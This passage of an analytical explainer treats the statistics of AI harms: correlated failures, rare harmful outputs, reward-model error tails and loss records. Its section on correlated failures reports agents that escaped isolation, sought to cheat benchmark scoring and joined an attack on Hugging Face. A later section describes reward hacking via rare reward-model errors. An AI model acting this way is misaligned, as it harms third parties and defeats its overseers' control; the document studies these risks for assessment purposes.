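A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite, but the effect remains at thresholds well below the ceiling. The average of two losses exceeds 100 units whenever their sum exceeds 200, and capping each loss at a million units does not change whether that happens. In a large enough pool, however, even the largest permitted loss is small compared with the total, and pooling starts to help again.

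### What a small correlation does to the total

All of this assumed independence. If every pair of harms has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². It is therefore

Var(S) = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The covariances soon make up most of the variance because there are so many pairs of events. With a million events and ρ = 0.001, the factor in brackets is about 1,001, so the standard deviation is about 32 times what it would be if the events were independent. For a million Pareto losses with index 3, this correlation raises Cantelli's bound on the probability that the total exceeds its mean by 100,000 units from 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 14. However large n becomes, the average loss varies at least as much as it would with 1/ρ independent events, which is 1,000 here.

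A shared flaw can easily produce such a correlation. Suppose a company deploys a new model each year for 10,000 incidents' worth of use, and each model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that adds 1 unit to every loss. The losses are otherwise independent Pareto losses with index 3. The correlation between two incidents is then only about 0.0013, but the probability of an annual excess above 9,000 units changes completely:

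| Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| True value | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cantelli, with the correlation | at most 1 in 760 |
| Cantelli, assuming independence | "at most" 1 in 11,000 |
| Single big jump, assuming independence | 1 in 73 million |

Cantelli's inequality with the correct variance gives a valid bound, which is nearly exact because the annual total has almost a two-point distribution. Both calculations that assume independence are badly wrong.

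Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, study losses that are independent once some shared quantity is known, such as whether the flaw exists. They prove that the big-jump rule still holds at high enough thresholds if no value of that quantity dominates the tail. In the example, the flaw adds at most 10,000 units in a year, so the rule is accurate again for an excess of 20,000 units.

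The analyst needs to know ρ but can't learn it by testing one model. If that model doesn't have the flaw, its losses look independent and have the usual variance. The flaw affects every test or none, so even a billion tests of one model provide only one observation of whether a model has the flaw.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model have the same learned parameters, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. The handoff may explain part of this, since the second agent depends on the first one's work. But the association between their failures weakened when the researchers replaced the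 second agent with a different model, which suggests that sharing a model also matters. Using a replacement from another vendor made no clear further difference.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of small open models made the same mistakes on factual questions. The correlation between the errors of two copies was about 0.7. Dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the factor in the variance formula, gives the equivalent number of independent forecasters. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were equivalent to hardly more. Errors of models from different families had a correlation of 0.4, so ten such models would be equivalent to about 2.2.

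Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that makes preferred answers more likely. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that measured correlations like these depend on how independence is defined. If some questions are hard, two models will tend to fail on the same ones even if their errors are otherwise unrelated. The experiments also compare answers to the same question, whereas users mostly send different queries, so the correlation between two random queries in a deployment should be much lower than 0.7. It would rise if many copies received the same input at once, for example after someone published a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

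Using several providers may not solve the problem, even if customers could look beyond the few companies that now dominate the market. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. It is uncertain whether this holds outside the simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes correlated failures as a risk for agents built on the same base model, but reports limited evidence of them in deployed systems.

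An incident in July 2026 shows how widely AI agents can share a harmful behaviour. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board, where they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the main model was an internal one and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

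The 90% is not an estimate of ρ for agents in general, because most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. Two possible causes of the correlation are also hard to separate. Copies of one model may reason alike when they face similar problems, and many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. The agents also recruited and helped one another, which testing each agent alone would have missed.

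METR also found that the group achieved things that single agents could not have. The harm was therefore not a sum of 700 separate harms, so the variance formula does not describe it. In such cases it is better to treat the whole group of agents as one unit of use, though this leaves an evaluator with far fewer observations.

An evaluator who can observe a system's components working together does not have to assume that they fail independently. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time and their failures are independent, all four succeed together 32% of the time. Without any assumption, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because their failures might never overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise this minimum by measuring how often groups of components succeed together. In one four-stage system, adding four such measurements to an initial ten raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%.

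### When the model or its users change

Model updates and new users break exchangeability, and both can arrive quickly. Trout and colleagues expect insurers' models to lag behind reality because the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months.

Testing every new version and discarding the old results would remedy this, but it leaves less data. If a developer runs 100,000 tests on each monthly version and users then send it a billion queries, there is up to a 99.99% chance that the month's largest loss will be larger than every loss in the tests.

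A compromise is to keep old results but give them less weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) develops prediction guarantees for data weighted in this way, with an allowance for how far the distribution has moved. Suppose the developer runs 100,000 new tests a month and halves the weight of old tests every month. The weights never add up to more than 200,000, so the bound on the chance that the next loss exceeds every recorded one never falls below about 1 in 200,000.

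Retesting after an update can also miss a rare, severe failure. If the update introduces the failure mode from the earlier example, which causes a loss of 1,000 units once in 100,000 queries, a retest of 10,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it.

If the mix of users changes but each group's losses keep the same distribution, a developer who knows which groups the users belong to can recompute the mean and variance from each group's new share of users. This does not work for a group that was absent from the tests, or for users who learn to exploit the model.

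Continuous monitoring does not assume that losses are exchangeable. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt the betting approach to the reliability of agent systems, and their guarantee holds whenever the analyst stops. A similar monitor for harm would update the product from the betting test for the mean after every loss. The analyst would set each stake before seeing the next loss. If the expected next loss, given everything so far, never exceeds the limit being tested, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the losses are dependent or their distribution drifts.

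Such a monitor can show that average harm has risen above a limit, but only after losses have occurred. When the tail is heavy, the catastrophe itself may trigger the alarm. For example, with a limit of 1.5 units and a stake of 10%, a single loss of about 290 units takes the product from 1 to 20.

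## What do tests of language models show about rare harmful outputs?

Models that refuse a harmful request almost every time will often comply if someone repeats it often enough. Researchers can measure rates of compliance down to about one answer in 10,000. In the main study that forecast rarer failures, more than a quarter of the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten. All these measurements are probabilities or scores with a fixed maximum, so their variance is finite and bounds based on the mean and variance apply to them. They don't measure the size of the loss that follows a harmful output.

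### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same query can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. With only one answer per query, a tester can hardly distinguish an elicitation probability of zero from one of 1 in 1,000.

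Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without jailbreak tricks. They drew 10,000 answers to each request from five open models, and a separate model judged which answers were harmful. For comparison, they took one answer per request with the model always choosing the most likely next word.

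| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B implies only that at least 74 in every million answers were harmful.

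The column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. But if the judge's mistakes were spread evenly, Olmo's result implies that it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. The same error rate would explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, though Llama's refusals may be harder to judge than Olmo's.

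### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, and still too few for rarer failures. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often, and then correcting for the alteration. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an answer x under the original and altered models, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average is still right, because

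Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x) = Σ p(x) h(x),

and the right-hand side is the elicitation probability.

Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 ordinary answers then has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the altered model gives the same harmful answers 10% of the time, 1,000 of its answers contain about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is then 100 × 0.001/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with an error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million answers to get the same error.

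That thousandfold saving assumes equal weights. The weights are uneven with real models, and Angell and colleagues report matching the ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Uneven weights can also bring back the problem of the missing failure mode. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability 1 in 20,000, and the altered model gives the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in a million. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In about one such sample in 1,000, the second kind appears and the estimate is about 500 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning right on average, even though nearly every estimate is too low.

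Angell and colleagues could check their results only against ordinary samples of 10,000 answers, in which a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering harmfully would do so once on average. Some of their estimates are far smaller. For Phi-4 and one request about humiliating someone, they estimate a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

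Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a chosen word the model's top prediction. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and events with known probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The strongest earlier alternative, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate, but they think an auditor of catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

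### A small change of wording

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing their meaning. Phi-4's estimated probability for the request about humiliation rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording, a 300-million-fold increase. Direct sampling confirms that wording matters, though the measured effect was smaller. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers sampled per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% when each was replaced by its worst rewording.

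So the estimate for a single query is a poor guide to what users will meet. To predict behaviour on unseen queries, Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in an evaluation set and treated the rest as the deployment. If F(τ) is the fraction of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

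These predictions were close to what happened in the other 70%. But the test was easy because it used new wordings of familiar requests. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that all of them landed in the deployment set is about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every request had versions on both sides of the split. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest probability in the evaluation set, so it cannot predict a query worse than all those tested.

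### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues do try to go beyond the evaluation set. Their forecast has three steps:

- Convert each query's elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
- Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
- Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries in deployment.

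If the line is log S(ψ) = b − cψ, then the forecast Q(n) of the highest elicitation probability satisfies

−log Q(n) = e^(−b/c) · n^(−1/c).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 32,000. In base 10, −log Q has then fallen from 6 to 4.5, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives a forecast of 1 in 2,400 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and once more gives 1 in 340 for the worst of 100,000.

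The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. To avoid repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, or of a key word in it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and tested most of them on deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a Gaussian curve to all the scores. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

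| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Gaussian curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a high probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the Gaussian curve did so 72% of the time.

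A smaller experiment, closer to practice, sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key information. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but so few answers cannot measure very small probabilities, which leaves less room for large errors. When at least one deployment query had an elicitation probability above one half but no evaluation query did, the forecast predicted that a deployment query would exceed one half 75% of the time.

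### Why a straight line?

The straight line amounts to assuming that the scores have a Gumbel tail. In extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can tend to only three families of distribution. The Fréchet family arises from power laws, the Weibull family from tails with an upper limit, and the Gumbel family from tails that fall roughly exponentially, so that their logarithm is roughly a straight line.

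Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with model training. The logarithm of a model's prediction error falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to train it. Trying more queries to find the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so a similar line might appear. This is a reason to try the method but does not prove that it works. Even if the maximum tends to a Gumbel, the line need not be straight over the range that matters. The Gaussian and lognormal distributions both have Gumbel maxima, but their tails curve on this plot.

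The assumption describes how elicitation probabilities approach 1, so it also does not imply that harm is heavy-tailed. When p is close to 1, −log p is close to 1 − p, so a straight line means that the fraction of queries with p within u of 1 is proportional to u^c.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' chatbot prompts labelled "toxic", looking at whether the model started its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a line through the top 50 of 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

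Schwarzer and Niekum trace forecasting errors to sampling noise, curvature of the tail, and kinds of prompt missing from the evaluation. Noise usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. Curvature can make it too high or too low, while missing kinds of prompt can only make it too low. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, an evaluation of 44 prompts would include none of these attacks 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would include at least one 94% of the time.

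The paper proposes training the model until the forecast fits, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in its two main experiments. But a model can become easier to forecast by becoming worse. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard reduced the error but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

### Errors in reward models

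An earlier debate about tails in AI safety concerned training rather than testing. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they add a penalty for moving far from the original model. They measure this distance by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) under P, where P is the new model's output distribution and Q is the original's.

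In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. For example, if the error follows the Pareto distribution with index 3, it exceeds t with probability t⁻³. Raising that probability to 1/t, and scaling down the rest to match, doubles the mean from 1.5 to about 3 for any large t, but the KL divergence is only about (2 ln t − 1)/t. That is 0.013 when t is 1,000 and 0.00003 when t is a million. A model could therefore get a high average reward from very rare, enormous errors in its favour, with no real improvement and almost no penalty. With an exponential tail, the same change gives a divergence of about 1 however large t is.

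The theorem also implies that an ambiguity set containing every distribution within some KL divergence of a heavy-tailed reference does not limit the mean harm, however small the permitted divergence. This is true even when the reference has a finite variance, as it does here. An order-1 Wasserstein ball at least limits the mean.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They used the Hill estimator, which estimates the shape parameter ξ from how far the largest observations exceed a high threshold on a logarithmic scale. For 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the estimate for the reward model Starling 7B did not stabilize, and the rewards looked roughly Gaussian. For 30,000 strings of random tokens, the estimate was about 0.20 in the upper part of the range. A shape parameter of 0.20 would mean a tail index of 5 and therefore a finite variance, but Kwa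 and colleagues consider the result consistent with a light tail. A search for high-reward inputs also found no extreme rewards, though it covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially. A tail that looks light is only limited reassurance, as simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) show. The simulations picked the highest-scoring of N answers using scores that contained errors. When the errors were clearly heavy-tailed, increasing N eventually made the result worse. With Student-t errors close to Gaussian, the result did not decline up to N = 512, but the theory predicts a decline at larger N.

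### Bounded scores that look heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. That maximum may be too high to matter for rewards without a preset scale, but it matters a great deal for scores between 0 and 1.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, collected 30,000 replies from each of four open models and had a classifier score their toxicity from 0 to 1. Fitting a tail to the top 5% of scores gave shape parameters between 0.9 and 1.2. Taken literally, these values imply an infinite variance, and for one model an infinite mean, which is impossible for scores that never exceed 1. Zhou then transformed the scores with the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no maximum, and refitted the tail to the top 1%. The shape parameters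 fell to between −0.18 and 0. The heavy tail had come from fitting an unbounded curve to scores clustered near their maximum. Zhou's protocol for tail claims is designed to catch this error, among others.

Other papers use "heavy-tailed" in a looser sense for bounded scales. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rates the severity of factual and other errors by 21 open models on a scale with eight levels above zero. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than an exponential on that scale. A power law was not the best fit for any model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) converts a reward r between 0 and 1 into 1/(1 − r) before applying the Hill estimator. The converted value can have infinite variance, although r cannot because it is bounded.

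### Bounding the number of harmful outputs

A bound based on the mean and variance works well for a count of harmful outputs, because each output adds either 0 or 1. If a randomly chosen query produces a harmful output with probability p, and n queries are independent, the count has mean np and variance np(1 − p), which is at most the mean. For a given p, these values are the same whether the harm is spread evenly over the queries or concentrated in a few.

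Tests can also give an upper confidence limit for p, the probability that an output is harmful. If p were above 3/N, the chance of seeing no harmful output in N independent tests would be below 5%. A developer who finds none in a million such tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3 in a million. Bahadur and Savage's theorem does not rule out this limit, because each output adds at most 1 to the count of harmful outputs.

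In a billion queries, the expected count is then at most 3,000. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of 3,500 or more to

3,000/(3,000 + 500²) = 1.2%.

This bound is valid and fairly tight if the judge is reliable, the queries are independent, and the test queries are a random sample of real use.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Jones and colleagues drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ, although they note that attackers adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues' benchmark contains only harmful requests, so converting its results into a rate per query requires knowing how common such requests are. Suppose harmful requests make up one query in 1,000, and the model answers one in 10,000 of them harmfully. A billion queries would then produce about 100 harmful answers. If users found wordings that worked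 one time in 100, the total would be about 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that do not reason step by step before answering. An agent that takes hundreds of actions has many more chances to go wrong, and its later actions depend on its earlier ones. The researchers suggest simulating users to extend the method to longer conversations.

Even an exact count of harmful outputs doesn't determine how large the losses will be. If 3,000 harmful outputs each cause an independent Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 unit, the chance that at least one loss exceeds 1,000 units is 3 in a million with a tail index of 3 and about 9% with an index of 1.5.

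## What do incident and loss records show about the size of AI harms?

Incident and loss records do not yet show whether AI losses have a finite variance. The main public databases count incidents and rate their severity on a short scale, and few AI losses have a known dollar value. Banks and insurers have better records of related losses, such as fraud, system failures and cyberattacks. Researchers who fitted power laws to those losses found tail indices well below 2, where the variance is infinite, and often below 1, where the mean is infinite too.

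### Severity ratings from 0 to 5

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about harm involving AI. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify these reports and rate their severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. Each incident has ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, which makes 30 ratings per incident.

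The ratings run from 0 to 5 and are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. They cannot give a tail index, which depends on how much rarer losses become as they grow by a known factor, such as ten. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5, or about one in 150. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all 1,498 incidents caused Pareto losses of at least 1 unit. The tail index then depends on the size of loss at which level 5 begins:

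| Smallest loss rated 5 | Tail index | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 units | 2.2 | finite variance |
| 100 units | 1.1 | infinite variance |
| 1,000 units | 0.7 | infinite mean |

Level 5 also includes every larger loss, so the ratings contain no information about how the tail falls beyond that point.

Giudici and colleagues calculate how concentrated each kind of harm is, but their indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the severity levels from 1 to 5, not whether a few incidents do most of the damage. Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.461 on one of the two main indices. That index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so nearly all incidents must have the same environmental rating. A separate measure in the paper indicates that this rating is low. The most "concentrated" harm is therefore one that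 hardly ever reaches a high rating, and Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

### How incidents get into the record

An incident enters the AI Incident Database only if the media cover it or someone submits it. Trout and colleagues expect growing public interest in AI to increase reporting. They also expect underreporting, because individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine and companies have a reputational motive to keep failures quiet. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has a much larger effect.

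Selective reporting can distort the tail of recorded losses as well as their number. Suppose the chance that a loss becomes public is proportional to its size, up to a threshold above which every loss becomes public. The density of a power law with tail index α falls like x^(−α−1). Below the threshold, the density of recorded losses is multiplied by x and falls like x^(−α), so the tail index appears to be one lower than it is. Losses with a true index of 3 would appear to have an index of 2, at which the variance becomes infinite.

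Secrecy about the largest losses would have the opposite effect. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) cites earlier research that found substantial bank losses missing from databases compiled from press reports. The paper's own data come from confidential reports that banks must make to the Federal Reserve, and no AI regulator has a comparable collection. The data contain 259,408 losses, while two earlier studies that relied on public information had about 7,300 and 2,400.

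### Incidents per unit of usage

Trout and colleagues compared growth in incidents with growth in AI usage. Their incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and misuse figures published by OpenAI and by Anthropic. Their usage index combines the numbers of users, messages, and units of text processed with business spending on access to models.

From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% over the period. When the researchers left out any one series, the fall was between 69% and 89%. When they left out pairs of series, only one of the 36 combinations showed a rise, which they attribute partly to missing data for 2023.

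The analysis came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author and has a commercial interest in AI insurance. The report acknowledges that the analysis has only three yearly data points and that its incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies blocked and allegations that courts have not decided. A falling rate of incidents is compatible with any tail index, and the report also states that the result gives no information about the distribution of losses.

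Trout and colleagues rely on examples to show the size of losses, ranging from the invented refund policy to the wrongful-death suits. They expect that some of these suits could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. In another case, from 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements by Google's AI search feature.

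More incidents would raise the largest loss even if the distribution of loss sizes stayed the same. The incident index rose by a factor of 3.8 in two years. If actual losses became that much more frequent, the largest loss in a year would typically become 2.4 times as large with a tail index of 1.5, and 1.6 times as large with a tail index of 3. The amounts in the examples grew far more, but Trout and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate a trend, and the larger amounts are allegations or predictions.

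They write that the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. One reason is that three providers of AI models account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could cause correlated losses at thousands of companies. Each company's loss might be modest, but the total loss from the defect could be enormous, so it matters whether harm is measured per company or per defect.

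### AI losses in dollars

Insurers usually estimate losses from closed claims, which are claims with a final payment. For AI agents, such records do not yet exist, according to Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They propose a method for pricing insurance against agents' mistakes, and use 31 public cases to check that their assumed losses are of a realistic size. Most of the cases are cyberattacks or software failures that did not involve modern AI. These five show the range:

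| Event | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Air Canada chatbot gives a customer wrong information | $812 |
| Lawyers submit citations invented by a chatbot | $5,000 |
| Knight Capital's trading software malfunctions, 2012 | $460 million |
| Faulty CrowdStrike update disrupts Delta's flights, 2024 | $500 million |
| Cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare, 2024 | $2.3 billion |

The last two figures are less certain than the table suggests, because Delta's is disputed and Change Healthcare's is a company projection. The largest loss is almost three million times the smallest. But these famous cases are not a random sample, so Xu and colleagues do not use them to estimate how often losses of a given size happen.

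Losses are assumed to be lognormal, which guarantees a finite variance. For an agent doing financial work, the assumed mean loss per claim is $501,000, and the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 1.5. A loss at least as large as Knight Capital's would then occur about once in 17 million claims. Under a Pareto distribution with the same mean, it would occur about once in 145,000 claims with a tail index of 1.5, but once in 2.6 billion with a tail index of 3. The 31 cases do not show which of these three distributions is closest to the truth.

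### Bank losses and cyber losses

In the absence of AI data, analysts can look at similar losses with longer records. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of the tail index from several fields, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds one for earthquakes:

| Losses | Estimated tail index |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Operational losses of banks | 0.7 to 1.2 |
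| Marine losses of a French insurer | about 0.9 |
| Fire losses recorded by a Belgian reinsurance broker | about 1 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |

All of these values imply infinite variance. Most are also lower than the 1.5 in the running example, which makes large losses much more common. A Pareto loss with an index of 0.65 exceeds 1,000 units about once in 89 incidents, compared with once in 32,000 when the index is 1.5.

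Operational losses come from failures of people, processes or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. The estimates for banks come from a 2004 study by Moscadelli, who used data that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had collected on eight lines of business. Six of the eight lines had a tail index below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two of those indices were significantly below 1 at the 95% level. The evidence for an infinite mean was therefore weak in most lines. In 2006, Nešlehová and colleagues examined what infinite-mean losses would imply for banks' risk management. The cyber estimates come from two studies that Eling published with co-authors in 2019 and 2020.

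*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* reports that infinite-mean models fitted its examples better overall than finite-mean ones, but that nobody can be sure real data come from an infinite-mean model. An analyst can also make the mean finite by cutting off the fitted distribution at some level or attaching a lighter tail beyond that level.

The usual alternative to a power law is a lognormal distribution with a large spread, and the two can be hard to tell apart. The earlier lognormal loss, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, has a tail that falls at the same average rate as a power law with index 0.7 between the level exceeded by 10% of losses and the level exceeded by 1%. That index is in the range estimated for cyber losses. The tail falls gradually faster at larger losses, but it reaches the rate of a power law with index 2 only at a loss with about a one in 400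 million chance of being exceeded. An analyst who fits a power law to the largest 10% of such losses would conclude that the mean is infinite, although every moment is finite. The distinction hardly matters for the plug-in bound, because samples of ordinary size badly underestimate the variance of this lognormal too.

### Banks that invest in AI

McLemore and Mihov use newer data to link operational losses to investment in AI. They studied 36 large US banking companies from 2010 to 2018, counting losses of at least $20,000. They measured each company's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 24% higher losses relative to assets, or about $12 million a quarter for the median company.

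Large losses also became more frequent. Most of the increase came from external fraud, system failures and problems with clients or products, and it was greater at companies with weaker risk management. To test whether AI investment caused the losses, McLemore and Mihov predicted each company's investment from how many science and engineering graduates it had already hired from universities strong in AI research. This earlier hiring made it easier to recruit AI specialists later, and the predicted investment was also associated with higher losses.

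The study does not identify which losses AI caused, and its data end before banks began using large language models. But its published averages give a rough estimate of the tail index. The largest 10% of losses averaged about 0.002% of a company's assets, and the largest 1% averaged about 0.012%, six times as much. For a power law, CVaR grows like β^(−1/α), so a tenfold reduction in β multiplies it by 10^(1/α). Setting this equal to 6 gives an index of about 1.3. Because the two averages are rounded, the index could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.5, and combining companies with different risks may also affect the result. Every value in that range implies a finite mean, unlike most of Moscadelli's estimates, and an infinite variance.

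### Harms without precedent

Borrowing a distribution from another field requires a judgement about how AI differs from that field. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) makes this judgement explicit. For a warehouse robot controlled by AI, for example, the analyst would start from the record of conventional robots. With a small probability ε, the model would replace the conventional outcome with one from a heavy-tailed distribution with shape parameter ξ. Experts would choose the initial values of ε and ξ, and the analyst would adjust them as data on the AI system arrived.

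This is a reasonable way to start, but the experts' choice of ξ determines whether the variance is finite, however small ε is. If ε is one in a million, data would take a very long time to correct a mistake about ξ.

Records of past losses also omit kinds of harm that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. A US federal terrorism insurance programme set a precedent by asking insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

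Such estimates could at least show what underwriters believe about the tail. Suppose they expect an AI incident costing $1 billion or more once in 100 years. Under a power law, the variance is finite only if incidents costing $100 billion or more are over 10,000 times rarer, which means less than one in a million years. If the underwriters expect one in 20,000 years, the implied tail index is about 1.15. These two frequencies are still opinions, but they are easier to discuss than a tail index.

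### Do thresholds or runaway errors produce heavy tails?

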